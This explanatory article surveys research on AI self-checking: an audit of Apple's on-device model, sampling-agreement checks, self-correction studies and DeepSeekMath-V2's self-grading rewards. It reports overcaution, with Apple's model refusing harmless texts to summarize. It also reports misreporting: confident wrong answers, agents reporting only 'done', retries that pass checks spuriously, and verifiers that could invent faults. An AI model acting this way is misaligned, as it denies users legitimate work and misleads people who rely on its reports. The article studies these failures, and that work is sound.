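| Factual questions answered wrongly with confidence | 67.9% | 66.0% | 35.7% | 54.3% |
| False-premise questions answered with an invention | 69.1% | 26.4% | 12.7% | 7.3% |
| Harmless texts it refused to summarize | 18.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Summaries judged faithful to the text | 86.2% | 81.3% | 74.3% | 68.1% |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

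Apple's model invented answers to questions with false premises and refused harmless texts, so no single change in its level of caution would fix both problems. Apple offers developers a more permissive setting for work on existing text, but it changed the outcome for only one of 304 texts. Users can see a refusal and turn to another tool, but an invented answer gives no visible sign that it is wrong.

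The comparison between models is less certain than the figures for Apple's model alone. The other models ran on a hosted service, while Apple's framework made its model fill in a fixed answer structure, which may make a model more likely to supply an answer. The auditors did not record which version of Apple's model they tested, so an update may have changed its behavior. They used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether summaries were faithful. A second model gave the same verdict 88% of the time, but no person checked the verdicts.

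Apple could also object to the choice of questions, since it tells developers that the model suits tasks such as summarization and extraction and is "not designed for world knowledge or advanced reasoning". That explains the low accuracy on trivia, but a model that lacks the knowledge could still decline to answer. The three peers are about as small and challenged far more of the false premises, and the even smaller LFM3-1.7B had one of the lowest hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience. The audit also covers only the on-device model, while the same framework gives developers access to larger models on Apple's servers, according to Apple's *Foundation Models* documentation.

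### Right and wrong answers look alike

The stated confidence of Apple's model averaged 98.8% on the factual questions, although it got more than two-thirds of them wrong. Its expected calibration error of 0.70 mostly reflects this gap. The AUROC of 0.47 is more informative. It is slightly below chance, so no threshold on stated confidence would help a developer separate right answers from wrong ones.

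Users might still notice something else in the text, such as a vague or unusually long answer. To test this, the auditors took 3,019 confident short answers, 858 right and 2,161 wrong, and measured 15 features that a user can see, including length, readability, hedging words and stated confidence. For each feature they calculated Cliff's delta, the probability that a right answer has the higher value minus the probability that a wrong one does. It is another way to write AUROC:

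$$\delta = 2\times\text{AUROC}-1$$

The largest difference was −0.052, for stated confidence, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.474.

Weak features can predict better in combination, so the auditors also trained two classifiers on all 15 to predict whether an answer was right. The classifiers reached AUROCs of 0.55 and 0.57, slightly better than chance, and the 95% interval for the first, 0.525 to 0.571, excludes 0.5. But the auditors had set 0.60 as the minimum for a marginally useful filter, and both classifiers fell short of it even after allowing for sampling error. The auditors also write that the errors of Apple's model are harder to detect than those of any peer model. Their figures do not support this, since the AUROC for Gemma is lower, at 0.542.

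All 15 features describe the form of an answer. Someone who knows the subject can recognize a false statement regardless of its form, and the auditors did not test human readers. Their result applies to users who do not know the answer, as is usually the case when someone asks a question.

### Signals from a single answer

The auditors compared several other signals that a developer can look for, using TriviaQA (trivia questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). This time the model answered in free text, so that it could reason first.

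| Signal | Answers needed | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Hedging compared with self-checking in the reasoning | 1 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Length of the answer | 1 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 5 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Answer length was somewhat informative for mathematics, probably because the model writes more when a problem is hard. The measure of hedging added no information once the auditors took length into account.

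These signals depend heavily on the model and the task. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested eight open models with up to 32 billion parameters, and output length reached an AUROC of 0.965 on one benchmark. The probability a model assigns to the words of its answer was even less dependable. In one 8-billion-parameter model, a higher probability was associated with right answers when reasoning was off and with wrong answers when it was on. Developers therefore have to retest a signal for each model, setting and task.

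Larger models can give much better confidence estimates, but estimates that are reliable on one task may mislead users on another. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports calibration errors of 0.033 for GPT-5.4 and 0.022 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on multiple-choice questions about scientific mechanisms. When the same models forecast whether a scientific advance was feasible, all were overconfident, with calibration errors between 0.16 and 0.31.

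### How agreement between samples works

The best signal in the audit came from asking the same question several times, much as Kalai and colleagues did with two answers. Because a model usually picks its tokens partly at random, the answers can differ. The check has four steps:

1. Put the question to the model $k$ times, each time in a fresh session.
2. Extract the final answers and group those that match.
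3. Divide the size of the largest group by $k$ to get the agreement.
4. Deliver the most common answer if the agreement reaches a threshold, and abstain if it does not.

Suppose an app uses five samples and an agreement threshold of 80%. A user asks when the Eiffel Tower opened, and the model answers 1889 all five times. Agreement is 100%, so the app delivers the answer. The user then asks when a small-town library opened, and the model answers 1904, 1911, 1904, 1923 and 1898. Only two answers match, so agreement is 40% and the app returns "I don't know."

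The method works when a model that lacks a fact gives many different answers. Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced this form of self-validation in 2023 as SelfCheckGPT, to detect hallucinations. Their version needs only the model's text output, not its internal probabilities or a reference database, so it suits developers who use a closed model such as Apple's.

Matching answers is easy when they are years or numbers. With sentences, "It opened in 1904" and "The opening was in 1904" should count as the same answer. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024, deals with this by grouping answers by meaning. As Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, describe the usual test, two answers belong together if each implies the other. The method then computes how widely the answers spread over the groups. In a simple version, where $p_c$ is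 the share of answers in group $c$,

$$H=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$$

Five answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0. The library example, with one group of two and three groups of one, gives 1.33, and five answers with different meanings give the maximum of 1.61. A high value is a warning that the model may be making the answer up.

### What abstaining achieved and what it cost

The auditors built this check around Apple's model, drawing five samples per question and using a threshold they had tuned on separate questions. On 76 of the false-premise questions, the number of confidently invented answers fell from 57 (75%) to 2 (3%). However, the model should abstain on all of these questions, so a program that refused everything would have scored even better.

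The test on 103 factual questions shows the cost. The counts below follow from the percentages in the paper.

| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers delivered | 44 | 24 |
| Wrong answers delivered | 59 | 5 |
| Answers withheld | 0 | 74 |
| Coverage | 100% | 28% |
| Claim precision | 43% | 83% |

The check cut silent failures by more than nine-tenths, but it left 74 of the 103 questions unanswered. Much of that silence was appropriate, since a perfect check would have withheld the 59 wrong answers and left coverage at 43%. However, the check also withheld 20 right answers, almost half of those the model could give. It removed 2.7 wrong answers for each right one lost, a ratio between those that Kalai and colleagues got for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 with a two-answer check.

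Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how bad a mistake is for the user. If a wrong answer loses one point, the check raises the total score from −15 to 19. The score with the check falls to 9 if the penalty is 3 points and to −21 if it is 9, so a user for whom mistakes are that bad would do better without the app.

Five answers also take five times the computation of one, which on a phone uses more battery and makes the user wait longer. The auditors suggest running the samples in parallel to shorten the wait, or taking several samples only when the stakes are high. They found most of the benefit came from the first five samples.

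### Errors that the model repeats

Sampling can't detect an error that the model makes every time. If a model gives a particular wrong answer with probability $p$ on each run, the chance that $k$ independent samples all give that answer is $p^k$. At $p = 0.6$, five samples all give the wrong answer only 8% of the time, so checking for disagreement usually flags the error. At 0.9 they agree on it 59% of the time, and at 0.99, 95% of the time. With twenty samples, agreement falls to 12% at 0.9 but only to 82% at 0.99. More samples give a better estimate of what the model tends to answer, but that answer may be an error it learned in training.

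To measure the effect, Tan and colleagues called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the original answer, and inconsistent otherwise. On science questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy separated right answers from inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.88, but from self-consistent errors with an AUROC of only 0.46. The definition almost guarantees a value near or below 0.5, because self-consistent errors have the lowest possible entropy and a right answer can at best tie with them.

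In the same study, self-consistent errors did not become rarer in larger Qwen and Llama models, although inconsistent errors did. Detection methods that don't rely on sampling were also less accurate on self-consistent errors. When the researchers asked Llama whether its own answer was true and used the probability of "true" as a score, the AUROC fell from 0.76 on inconsistent errors to 0.63 on self-consistent ones. For a classifier trained on the model's internal activity, it fell from 0.92 to 0.79.

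A second model can catch some of these errors. Among the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated a mistake, Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same mistake on only 9.6%. When Tan and colleagues added a classifier that used another model's internal activity, detection of Llama-3.1-8B's self-consistent errors rose from 0.79 to 0.87. Coding agents' failures overlap more, as noted earlier, so the gain from a second model depends on the task.

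Reasoning before answering makes a model's remaining errors more repetitive. Althoubi showed this with two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, which keeps everything else about the model the same. For each problem he took the wrong answers among eight samples and calculated the chance that two of them match:

$$C=\sum_a\frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of wrong answers and $n_a$ is the number that give the answer $a$. If three wrong answers are 12 and one is 15, three of the six pairs match and $C$ is 0.5. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, $C$ averaged 0.30 for the 32-billion-parameter model without reasoning and 0.49 with it. $C$ was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons across five benchmarks and two model sizes.

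Reasoning also cut the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right, from 37% to 14% on average. Users of a reasoning model therefore see fewer errors, but repeated sampling is less likely to expose those that remain.

### Sampling in larger models

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined larger commercial models. Fifty-three participants from a graduate computer science course drew 50 samples per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases. The agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, so an app that used 80% agreement as its check would have delivered many wrong answers that appeared validated. Samples from the smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed less often, and its high-agreement answers to the same questions were wrong 36% of the time.

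The course participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions. Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with recorded versions, and GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with one another more than the mini model's did but were no more accurate. An exploratory check on three Claude models, up to Opus 4.7, also found overconfidence. On 50 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy had a correlation of 0.31 with agreement among its answers and 0.21 with its stated confidence, but both figures were too uncertain to show which measure was the better predictor.

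Part of this false agreement may come from stable preferences for one wrong option. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) tried to separate such preferences from other causes and found that the preferences did not account for all the wrong agreement in the frontier models it covered.

Sampling did better on the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, drew five answers to each of 1,037 older test questions from several reasoning models. GPT-5's first answer was wrong on about 28 questions, and a majority vote corrected 18 of them without making any right answer wrong. This is evidence against Ku's conclusion that the errors of frontier models are deterministic and that voting has little to correct.

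Abstaining whenever GPT-5's five answers differed would have been a poor use of the same samples. They differed on about 75 questions, and an app that withheld its answer to all of them would have avoided between 18 and 28 errors but lost between 47 and 57 right answers, which is at least 1.7 right answers lost for each error avoided. With Apple's model, by contrast, most of the withheld answers were wrong. Abstaining on disagreement therefore suits a model that is often wrong, while a highly accurate model gains more by delivering the majority answer.

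### Changing answers in public chatbots

Chatbot users normally ask a question once, so they can't see whether asking again would have produced a different answer. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, released in October 2026 by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, offers some evidence from outside the laboratory. Full Fact's staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and marked the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were accurate and reliable, but the staff found clear inconsistencies in a handful of cases. In one, a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

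Some chatbots also presented outdated information as current, and several described rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied across the whole country. If a chatbot makes the same error each time, asking again would not expose it.

A chatbot's answer can also change from one day to the next because it found a new web page or the company updated the model, rather than because of the random variation that SelfCheckGPT uses. In an earlier trial, Full Fact's reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models about false claims shortly before publishing fact checks of those claims, and recorded 39 major errors in five months. When they asked again after publication, every model that had mistaken a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window for a real one gave the right answer. Some of the corrections cited Full Fact's own articles, so in those cases the models had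 new evidence.

Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro still described an AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real. Google replied that the trial had used outdated models through a developer channel, and that Google's website debunked the same claims when the company retested them. OpenAI also said that using its models through a programming interface differs from ordinary use of ChatGPT. The trial's findings may therefore not fully apply to consumer products, but developers who build apps on those interfaces get the versions that Full Fact tested.

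## Asking a model to check and revise its own answer

Repeated sampling compares answers from separate sessions, so the model never sees what it wrote before. Another form of self-validation shows the model its own answer and asks it to think again:

1. The model answers a question.
2. It receives the question and its answer, with an instruction to look for mistakes.
3. It answers again, and the user gets the new version.

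Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction, because the model gets no outside evidence between the steps.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes one example in which review corrected an answer and another in which it introduced an error. In the first, Christina invites 16 friends to a party, expects a quarter of them not to come, and plans 0.75 gift bags per invited guest at $2 each. GPT-3.5 both subtracted the absent guests and multiplied by 0.75, which gave $18. On review it corrected the answer to $24, although its explanation of the mistake was muddled. In the second, Terry eats two yogurts a day for 30 days, at four for $5. GPT-3.5 correctly calculated $75, then wrongly identified a mistake on review and changed the answer.

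### Early gains and later losses

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) was one of two methods from 2023 that made the idea popular. It had a model criticize and rewrite its own output up to four times. In dialogue, raters preferred GPT-4's revised reply to the original in 75% of comparisons. In mathematics, GPT-4's accuracy rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. The criticism was weak, since ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the math problems was that everything looked good. When an outside source told the model which answers were wrong, the gain in mathematics rose above 5 points.

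Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, broke the review into small factual questions. For example, if a model lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, it then writes the question "Where was Hillary Clinton born?", answers it with Chicago, and drops her from the list. The model answered about 70% of these narrow questions correctly, while only 17% of the entries in its original lists were right.

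The best version of this check cut the average number of wrong entries per list from 2.95 to 0.68 and the number of correct ones from 0.59 to 0.38. It removed about eleven wrong entries for each correct one lost, but nearly two-thirds of the remaining entries were still wrong. The check worked better when the model answered the questions without its draft in the prompt, because a model tends to repeat errors that are in its prompt. In biographies, the share of correct facts rose from 56% to 71%, while the average number of facts fell from 16.6 to 12.3.

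Huang and colleagues then tested self-correction on the mathematics problems of GSM8K and on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

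They traced much of the difference from earlier results to the way researchers had run the tests:

- **Answer keys.** Some studies stopped the revision as soon as the answer key showed that the model was right, so a review could never spoil a right answer. With this help GPT-3.5 reached 84.3% on GSM8K. Without it, the score fell to 74.7%.
- **Weak first prompts.** One Self-Refine task was to write text using 20 to 30 given words, but the first prompt did not clearly say to use all of them. Revision raised the share of words used from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirement at the start, GPT-3.5 used 81.8% in its first attempt and 75.1% after revision.
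- **Unequal computation.** In another method, copies of a model debate their answers. Nine responses produced in a debate gave 83.0% on GSM8K, and a simple majority vote over nine independent responses gave 88.2%.

The tasks also differed. Revision can nearly always make a dialogue reply a bit more helpful, and a list gets more precise when the model drops a doubtful name. But a mathematics problem has one right answer, so a model that abandons it will replace it with a wrong one.

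### Harm, recovery and starting accuracy

When a model reviews its answer, a right answer can stay right or become wrong, and a wrong answer can become right or stay wrong. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) counts these four outcomes for 29 open models. The harm rate $h$ is the share of right answers that become wrong, and the recovery rate $r$ is the share of wrong answers that become right.

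Suppose a model answers $N$ questions with initial accuracy $a$. It starts with $aN$ right answers and $(1-a)N$ wrong ones. Revision repairs $r(1-a)N$ of the wrong answers and spoils $haN$ of the right ones. Dividing the difference by $N$ gives the change in accuracy:

$$\Delta=(1-a)\,r-a\,h$$

A model with 95% accuracy gets 950 of 1,000 questions right and 50 wrong. If revision corrects 30% of the wrong answers (the recovery rate) and spoils 2% of the right ones (the harm rate), it repairs 15 answers but spoils 19, so accuracy falls to 94.6%. At the same rates, revision would repair 120 answers and spoil 12 for a model that starts at 60%, raising its accuracy to 70.8%.

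Revision raises accuracy only if $h$, the share of right answers it makes wrong, is below $r(1-a)/a$, where $a$ is the model's initial accuracy and $r$ is the share of wrong answers it corrects. For the model at 95%, that limit is about 1.6%. For a given $r$, the limit falls as initial accuracy rises, so a more accurate model has to keep its right answers more reliably.

### Results for 29 open models

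Zhang used GSM8K, BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about a passage, and Corr2Cause, which tests whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 model settings on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. Many of the losses were small, and 12 of the 20 on BoolQ were under one percentage point. But Devstral-2's accuracy on BoolQ fell from 91% to 30%, which is far below chance for yes-or-no questions, so the scoring program may have failed to read many of its revised answers.

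Zhang gives the full transition counts for a few settings:

| Model and test | Stayed right | Spoiled | Repaired | Stayed wrong | Harm rate | Recovery rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 186 | 44 | 381 | 708 | 19.1% | 35.0% | +25.5 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 1,005 | 44 | 130 | 140 | 4.2% | 48.1% | +6.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 2,762 | 159 | 122 | 227 | 5.4% | 35.0% | −1.1 points |
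| OLMo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 2,767 | 40 | 96 | 367 | 1.4% | 20.7% | +1.7 points |

Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ each repaired 35% of their errors. The smaller model gained 25.5 points because it had 1,089 errors to repair. The larger model had only 349 and lost accuracy, even though it changed a much smaller share of its correct answers to wrong ones.

Despite the large gain, 752 of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,319 answers were still wrong after revision. The model had changed almost a fifth of its right answers to wrong ones. A user who saw only the final answers could not tell which had changed.

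Some of the repairs may not have corrected faulty reasoning. In Zhang's summary, Llama-3.1-70B initially scores 35.5% on GSM8K, while Huang and colleagues measured 62% for the older Llama-2-70B on a sample of the same test. One of Zhang's documented runs limited answers to 256 tokens, which can cut off a solution before it reaches a result. A second attempt might then succeed just by finishing or using the expected format.

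The Corr2Cause scores are also hard to interpret. Three different models start at exactly 84.77%, which is unlikely unless they gave nearly every question the same answer. If so, the rise of Qwen3-Coder-30B from 56.1% to 83.7% could partly reflect a shift toward that answer.

### Wording and the decision to revise

Zhang tested 11 models on BoolQ, keeping their first answers fixed and varying the instruction to reconsider. The five versions ranged from strongly encouraging the model to keep its answer to strongly encouraging it to change. Average accuracy fell with all five, but least with a neutral instruction to check for consistency and change the answer only if the passage clearly contradicted it. Under pressure to switch, models corrected more wrong answers, but the number of correct answers they changed to wrong ones grew faster.

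An overly cautious review instruction can also prevent the model from correcting anything. In a mathematics run with OLMo-3-7B, the instruction told the model to keep its previous answer unless it found a concrete contradiction. The procedure never replaced an answer, so the model had the same 533 right answers before and after the review, and the harm and recovery rates were both zero.

A system could instead decide case by case whether to revise. Zhang trained classifiers, which Zhang calls gates, on questions with known answers to predict whether a revision will help. A gate uses signals from the first answer, such as its length, its format and the probabilities the model assigned to it. If the gate predicts no benefit, the system delivers the first answer without generating a second. Unlike training a model to check its own work, this method doesn't change the language model.

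| Model and test | Never revise | Always revise | Revise when the gate allows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

The gate turned a loss into a gain for Qwen2.5-7B, added almost nothing for Llama and blocked all the improvement for Qwen3-Coder. Zhang therefore added a selector to choose among the three policies for each model and test. The selected policy still scored below the first answers in 10 of the 82 settings. A developer would need labeled questions from the intended use to build the gate or the selector, and Zhang did not test whether either transfers to new tasks.

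Zhang discloses gaps in the study's records. The original answer-by-answer files survive for only two of the settings the study checks in detail, OLMo-3-7B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus on GSM8K. For Phi, about half of the first reasoning traces hit their length limit before they finished. Results for the other settings come from a summary table, and their runs did not all use the same procedure.

An older plot shows Llama-3.1-70B falling from about 35.5% to 8.3% on GSM8K, while the summary table shows it rising to 36.1%. Zhang could not establish how the two runs relate. Zhang also could not confirm for every gate that the training and test questions were separate, and any overlap would make a gate look better than it is. The formula holds regardless, but the gate results are exploratory. The study also leaves out commercial frontier models.

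### Do stronger models correct less?

In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) argues that better models correct a smaller share of their errors. Li gave three models 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems, then had each model judge and revise only its wrong answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Errors | Errors it recognized | Errors it repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94% | 30 | 17 (57%) | 5 (17%) |
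| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66% | 168 | 137 (82%) | 45 (27%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70% | 148 | 15 (10%) | 43 (29%) |

Li's explanation is that weaker models often make arithmetic errors, which a second look can fix, while stronger ones misread the problem or choose the wrong approach. But three more repairs would have brought DeepSeek level with GPT-3.5, and the 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek's repair rate (6% to 35%) overlaps those of both other models. The models also classified their own errors, so the evidence for deeper mistakes depends on the models' ability to judge their own work, which is what was being tested.

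The model that recognized more of its errors did not repair more of them. GPT-3.5 recognized most of its errors but repaired only about a quarter. Haiku recognized few but repaired slightly more than GPT-3.5 did, probably because solving a problem again sometimes gives the right answer even if the model hasn't recognized its error. GPT-3.5's high detection rate may mean little, because a model that calls every answer wrong would recognize 100% of its errors. Li did not test the models on their right answers, so it is not known how often they would call a right answer wrong or replace it with a wrong one.

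*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), a later comparison of five models, gives mixed support to Li's claim. On the open-ended questions in BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the paper's counts imply that Gemini 3 Pro repaired about 9% of its errors, while the four weaker models repaired 14% to 24% of theirs. On logic puzzles, however, Gemini repaired all of its errors, though it had made only seven.

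Even if two models correct the same share of their wrong answers, the stronger one can spoil fewer right answers before its accuracy falls. In Li's test, DeepSeek-Chat would have lost accuracy if it had spoiled more than 5 of its 470 right answers, whereas GPT-3.5 could have spoiled up to 45 of its 332. Some strong models stay within this limit. On the open-ended questions, Gemini 3 Pro spoiled about 0.5% of its right answers, and its accuracy rose from 80.9% to 82.3%.

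### Tasks with answers that are easy to check

The logic puzzles of Stav and colleagues are Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problems. The model has to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause of a formula holds. For example, the clauses "$x_1$ or $x_2$" and "not $x_1$ or $x_3$" both hold if $x_1$ and $x_3$ are true. Finding such values can be very hard, but checking them only means going through the clauses one by one and requires no outside information.

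Revision raised Mistral Large's accuracy from 34.6% to 65.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 75.6% to 93.6%. Across the five models, it removed an average of 66% of the errors, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. Part of the gain may come from the prompts, as in the Self-Refine example. Stav and colleagues told the models to check each clause in turn when reviewing an answer, but only to satisfy all the clauses when first writing it. They did not compare revision with a majority vote that uses the same amount of computation.

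They then asked two language models to rate how easy it is to verify answers in each of 23 BIG-Bench tasks. Tasks rated easier to verify tended to gain more from revision (correlation 0.65). Accuracy rose by 16.2 points on zebra puzzles, where clues determine which person owns what, and fell by 4.3 points on film recommendations.

On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, revision improved scores on average but changed many answers in both directions. Claude Haiku 4.5 initially answered 22 of 200 questions correctly. Revision corrected 22 wrong answers but made 17 of the 22 right ones wrong, leaving 27 right. A model that answers so few questions correctly and changes so many of its right answers is probably replacing one guess with another.

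Research decisions are much harder to check than logic puzzles. *Sci∏vot* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gave frontier models 248 choices between an AI agent's original research plan and a version based on a senior researcher's correction. In one case, the agent wanted to switch to a larger model after a small one scored zero on a coding test, but the fault was in the scoring program. Reconsidering did not consistently improve the models' choices, and it sometimes led them to switch from the better plan to the agent's original one. The researchers selected cases on which model responses varied, so the results do not measure research judgment in general.

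People do better than models at reviewing their own answers. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, gave people and models the same questions twice, showing them their first answer the second time. On multiple-choice mathematics, people's average accuracy rose from 83% to 88%, while the change for five models ranged from −1.4 to +0.5 points. On guessing a film rating from the text of a review, people's error fell by 18%, while every model's error grew. Two newer models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, showed the same pattern.

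Tao and colleagues argue that a model cannot reduce its uncertainty without outside information, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because the people in the experiment received none either. The SAT results also show that a model can extract more from a question by working on it longer. The lack of outside information is a hard limit when the model never learned a fact it needs, but it matters less when the answer follows from the question.

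### Repairing an error and warning about it

Revision reduces silent failures only when it corrects a wrong answer. If the revised answer is still wrong, the user gets no warning. Some prompts also remove signs of doubt from the response. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, Stav and colleagues told the model not to apologize or mention that it was correcting a mistake. When an agent reviews a finished task and reports only "done", the user also doesn't see any doubts raised in the review.

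Accuracy and silent failure can rise together. *Show Your Work* (2026) tested ten small open models on questions about company filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. A check-and-retry step raised accuracy by 0.1 to 3.9 points, but it did not reduce confident wrong answers for any model and significantly increased them for four. On a retry, a model could find a line in the filing that contained its wrong value and then pass the check. Of 177 answers that Phi-4 retried, 16 became confident errors. Reasoning before answering reduced such errors in all five models ranked with a reasoning mode, but it used 8 to 67 times as many tokens.

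*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, on 7,227 trivia questions. The model answered each question, judged its answer correct or incorrect with a single letter, and then answered again, so the experiment shows both how well it corrects errors and how well it flags them. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% on the second attempt. The model judged 98% of its right answers correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones.

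Applied to 1,000 questions, these percentages give roughly the following results for three ways a developer could use the second look:

| What the user receives | Right, no warning | Wrong, no warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer only | 755 | 245 | 0 |
| Revised answer only | 792 | 208 | 0 |
| First answer, with a warning if the model rejects it | 740 | 167 | 93 |

The warning removes about twice as many silent failures as the revision does, and it is usually justified, since it appears beside only about 15 right answers. But the revision produces more right answers. A developer could combine the two by showing the revised answer with the verdict on the first. Without the verdict, users would still get an unmarked wrong answer in more than 50 of the 78 cases where the model had recognized its error, because most of its replacements were wrong too.

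The 3.7-point gain may overstate the effect of the review itself. The first prompt included an instruction not to reason or explain, but Gemma's second answers often contained reasoning. GPT-4o graded both sets of answers, and its grades matched a simple text comparison for 93% of the first answers and 84% of the second. Some of the improvement could come from letting Gemma reason or from more lenient grading of longer answers.

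Kumaran and colleagues also looked for the source of the verdict in the model's internal activations. They recorded these at the line break right after the answer, before the model reached the instruction to verify, and trained a simple classifier to predict the verdict from them. The classifier separated endorsed answers from rejected ones with an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.91 for the best combination of other signals, which included stated confidence. Among wrong answers alone, the classifier's AUROC was 0.96, compared with 0.74 for stated confidence.

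These figures measure how well the activations predict the model's verdict on its own answer, and that verdict was favorable for two-thirds of the errors. Predicting which repairs would succeed was much harder. For wrong answers that the model changed, the activations had an AUROC of 0.61, and the other signals were no better than chance. Developers who use a closed model through an API usually cannot read its activations, so they must rely on the verdict and the stated confidence.

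## Models trained to judge their own work

In the reviews described so far, researchers told a model to review its answer, and it did so with whatever ability it already had. A developer can also train a model to judge its own work. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, a scoring program or another model gives that output a reward, and training makes outputs with high rewards more likely. If part of the reward depends on how accurately the model judges its own work, it should get better at doing so. DeepSeek has tried this with mathematical proofs, and OpenAI with reports on whether an answer followed its instructions. Anthropic trains its Claude models to be honest and has measured how truthfully they summarize coding sessions that went wrong.

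### Grading proofs without an answer key

Training in mathematics usually rewards a model when its final answer matches an answer key. But a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and many proofs have no final answer to compare. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a DeepSeek model that writes a proof in ordinary language and then grades it.

Self-grading did not work without special training. When a model wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to claim success even where a separately trained checker easily found flaws. The researchers therefore built the checker, which they call the verifier, first. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to grade a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or gaps got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one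 got 0. The verifier learned to list a proof's faults and predict its grade. If the experts gave the grade $s$ and the verifier predicted $s'$, its reward was

$$R_{\text{score}}=1-|s'-s|$$

Under this reward, a verifier that gives a bad proof the right grade gets full marks even if the faults it lists do not exist. To fix this, the researchers had mathematicians score the verifier's analyses, then used those scores to train another model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed faults were real and justified the proof's grade. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so inventing faults lowered the reward.

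After this change, the analyses' average quality score rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted grades stayed as accurate as before. The real improvement may be smaller, because the meta-verifier assigned those scores and the verifier had been trained to get high scores from it.

### A reward for admitting a flawed proof

The last step was to train the model that writes the proofs. It produces a proof $Y$ and then a self-analysis $Z$ that ends in a grade $s'$. The verifier grades the proof, which gives $s$, and also judges the self-analysis. If both parts have the required format, the reward is

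$$R=0.76\,s+0.24\,\bigl(1-|s'-s|\bigr)\,R_{\text{meta}}(Z)$$

where $R_{\text{meta}}(Z)$ is the quality of the self-analysis, from 0 to 1. With a well-argued self-analysis, the rewards are as follows.

| Verifier's grade for the proof | Model's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | at most 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model that cannot solve a problem therefore does better by admitting it. It does better still by repairing the proof before submitting it, since a complete proof scores 0.76 by itself. The instructions to the model also state that presenting a wrong solution as correct is the worst possible response, and they include the warning "If you cheat, we will know".

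The formula also sets how sure the model should be before it claims success. Suppose it thinks its proof is complete with probability $q$ and worthless otherwise. Claiming a 1 earns the honesty bonus with probability $q$, and claiming a 0 earns it with probability $1-q$, so claiming a 1 has the higher expected reward once $q$ exceeds 0.5. A test that takes off one point for each wrong answer sets the same threshold. A user who needs 90% certainty would want a higher threshold.

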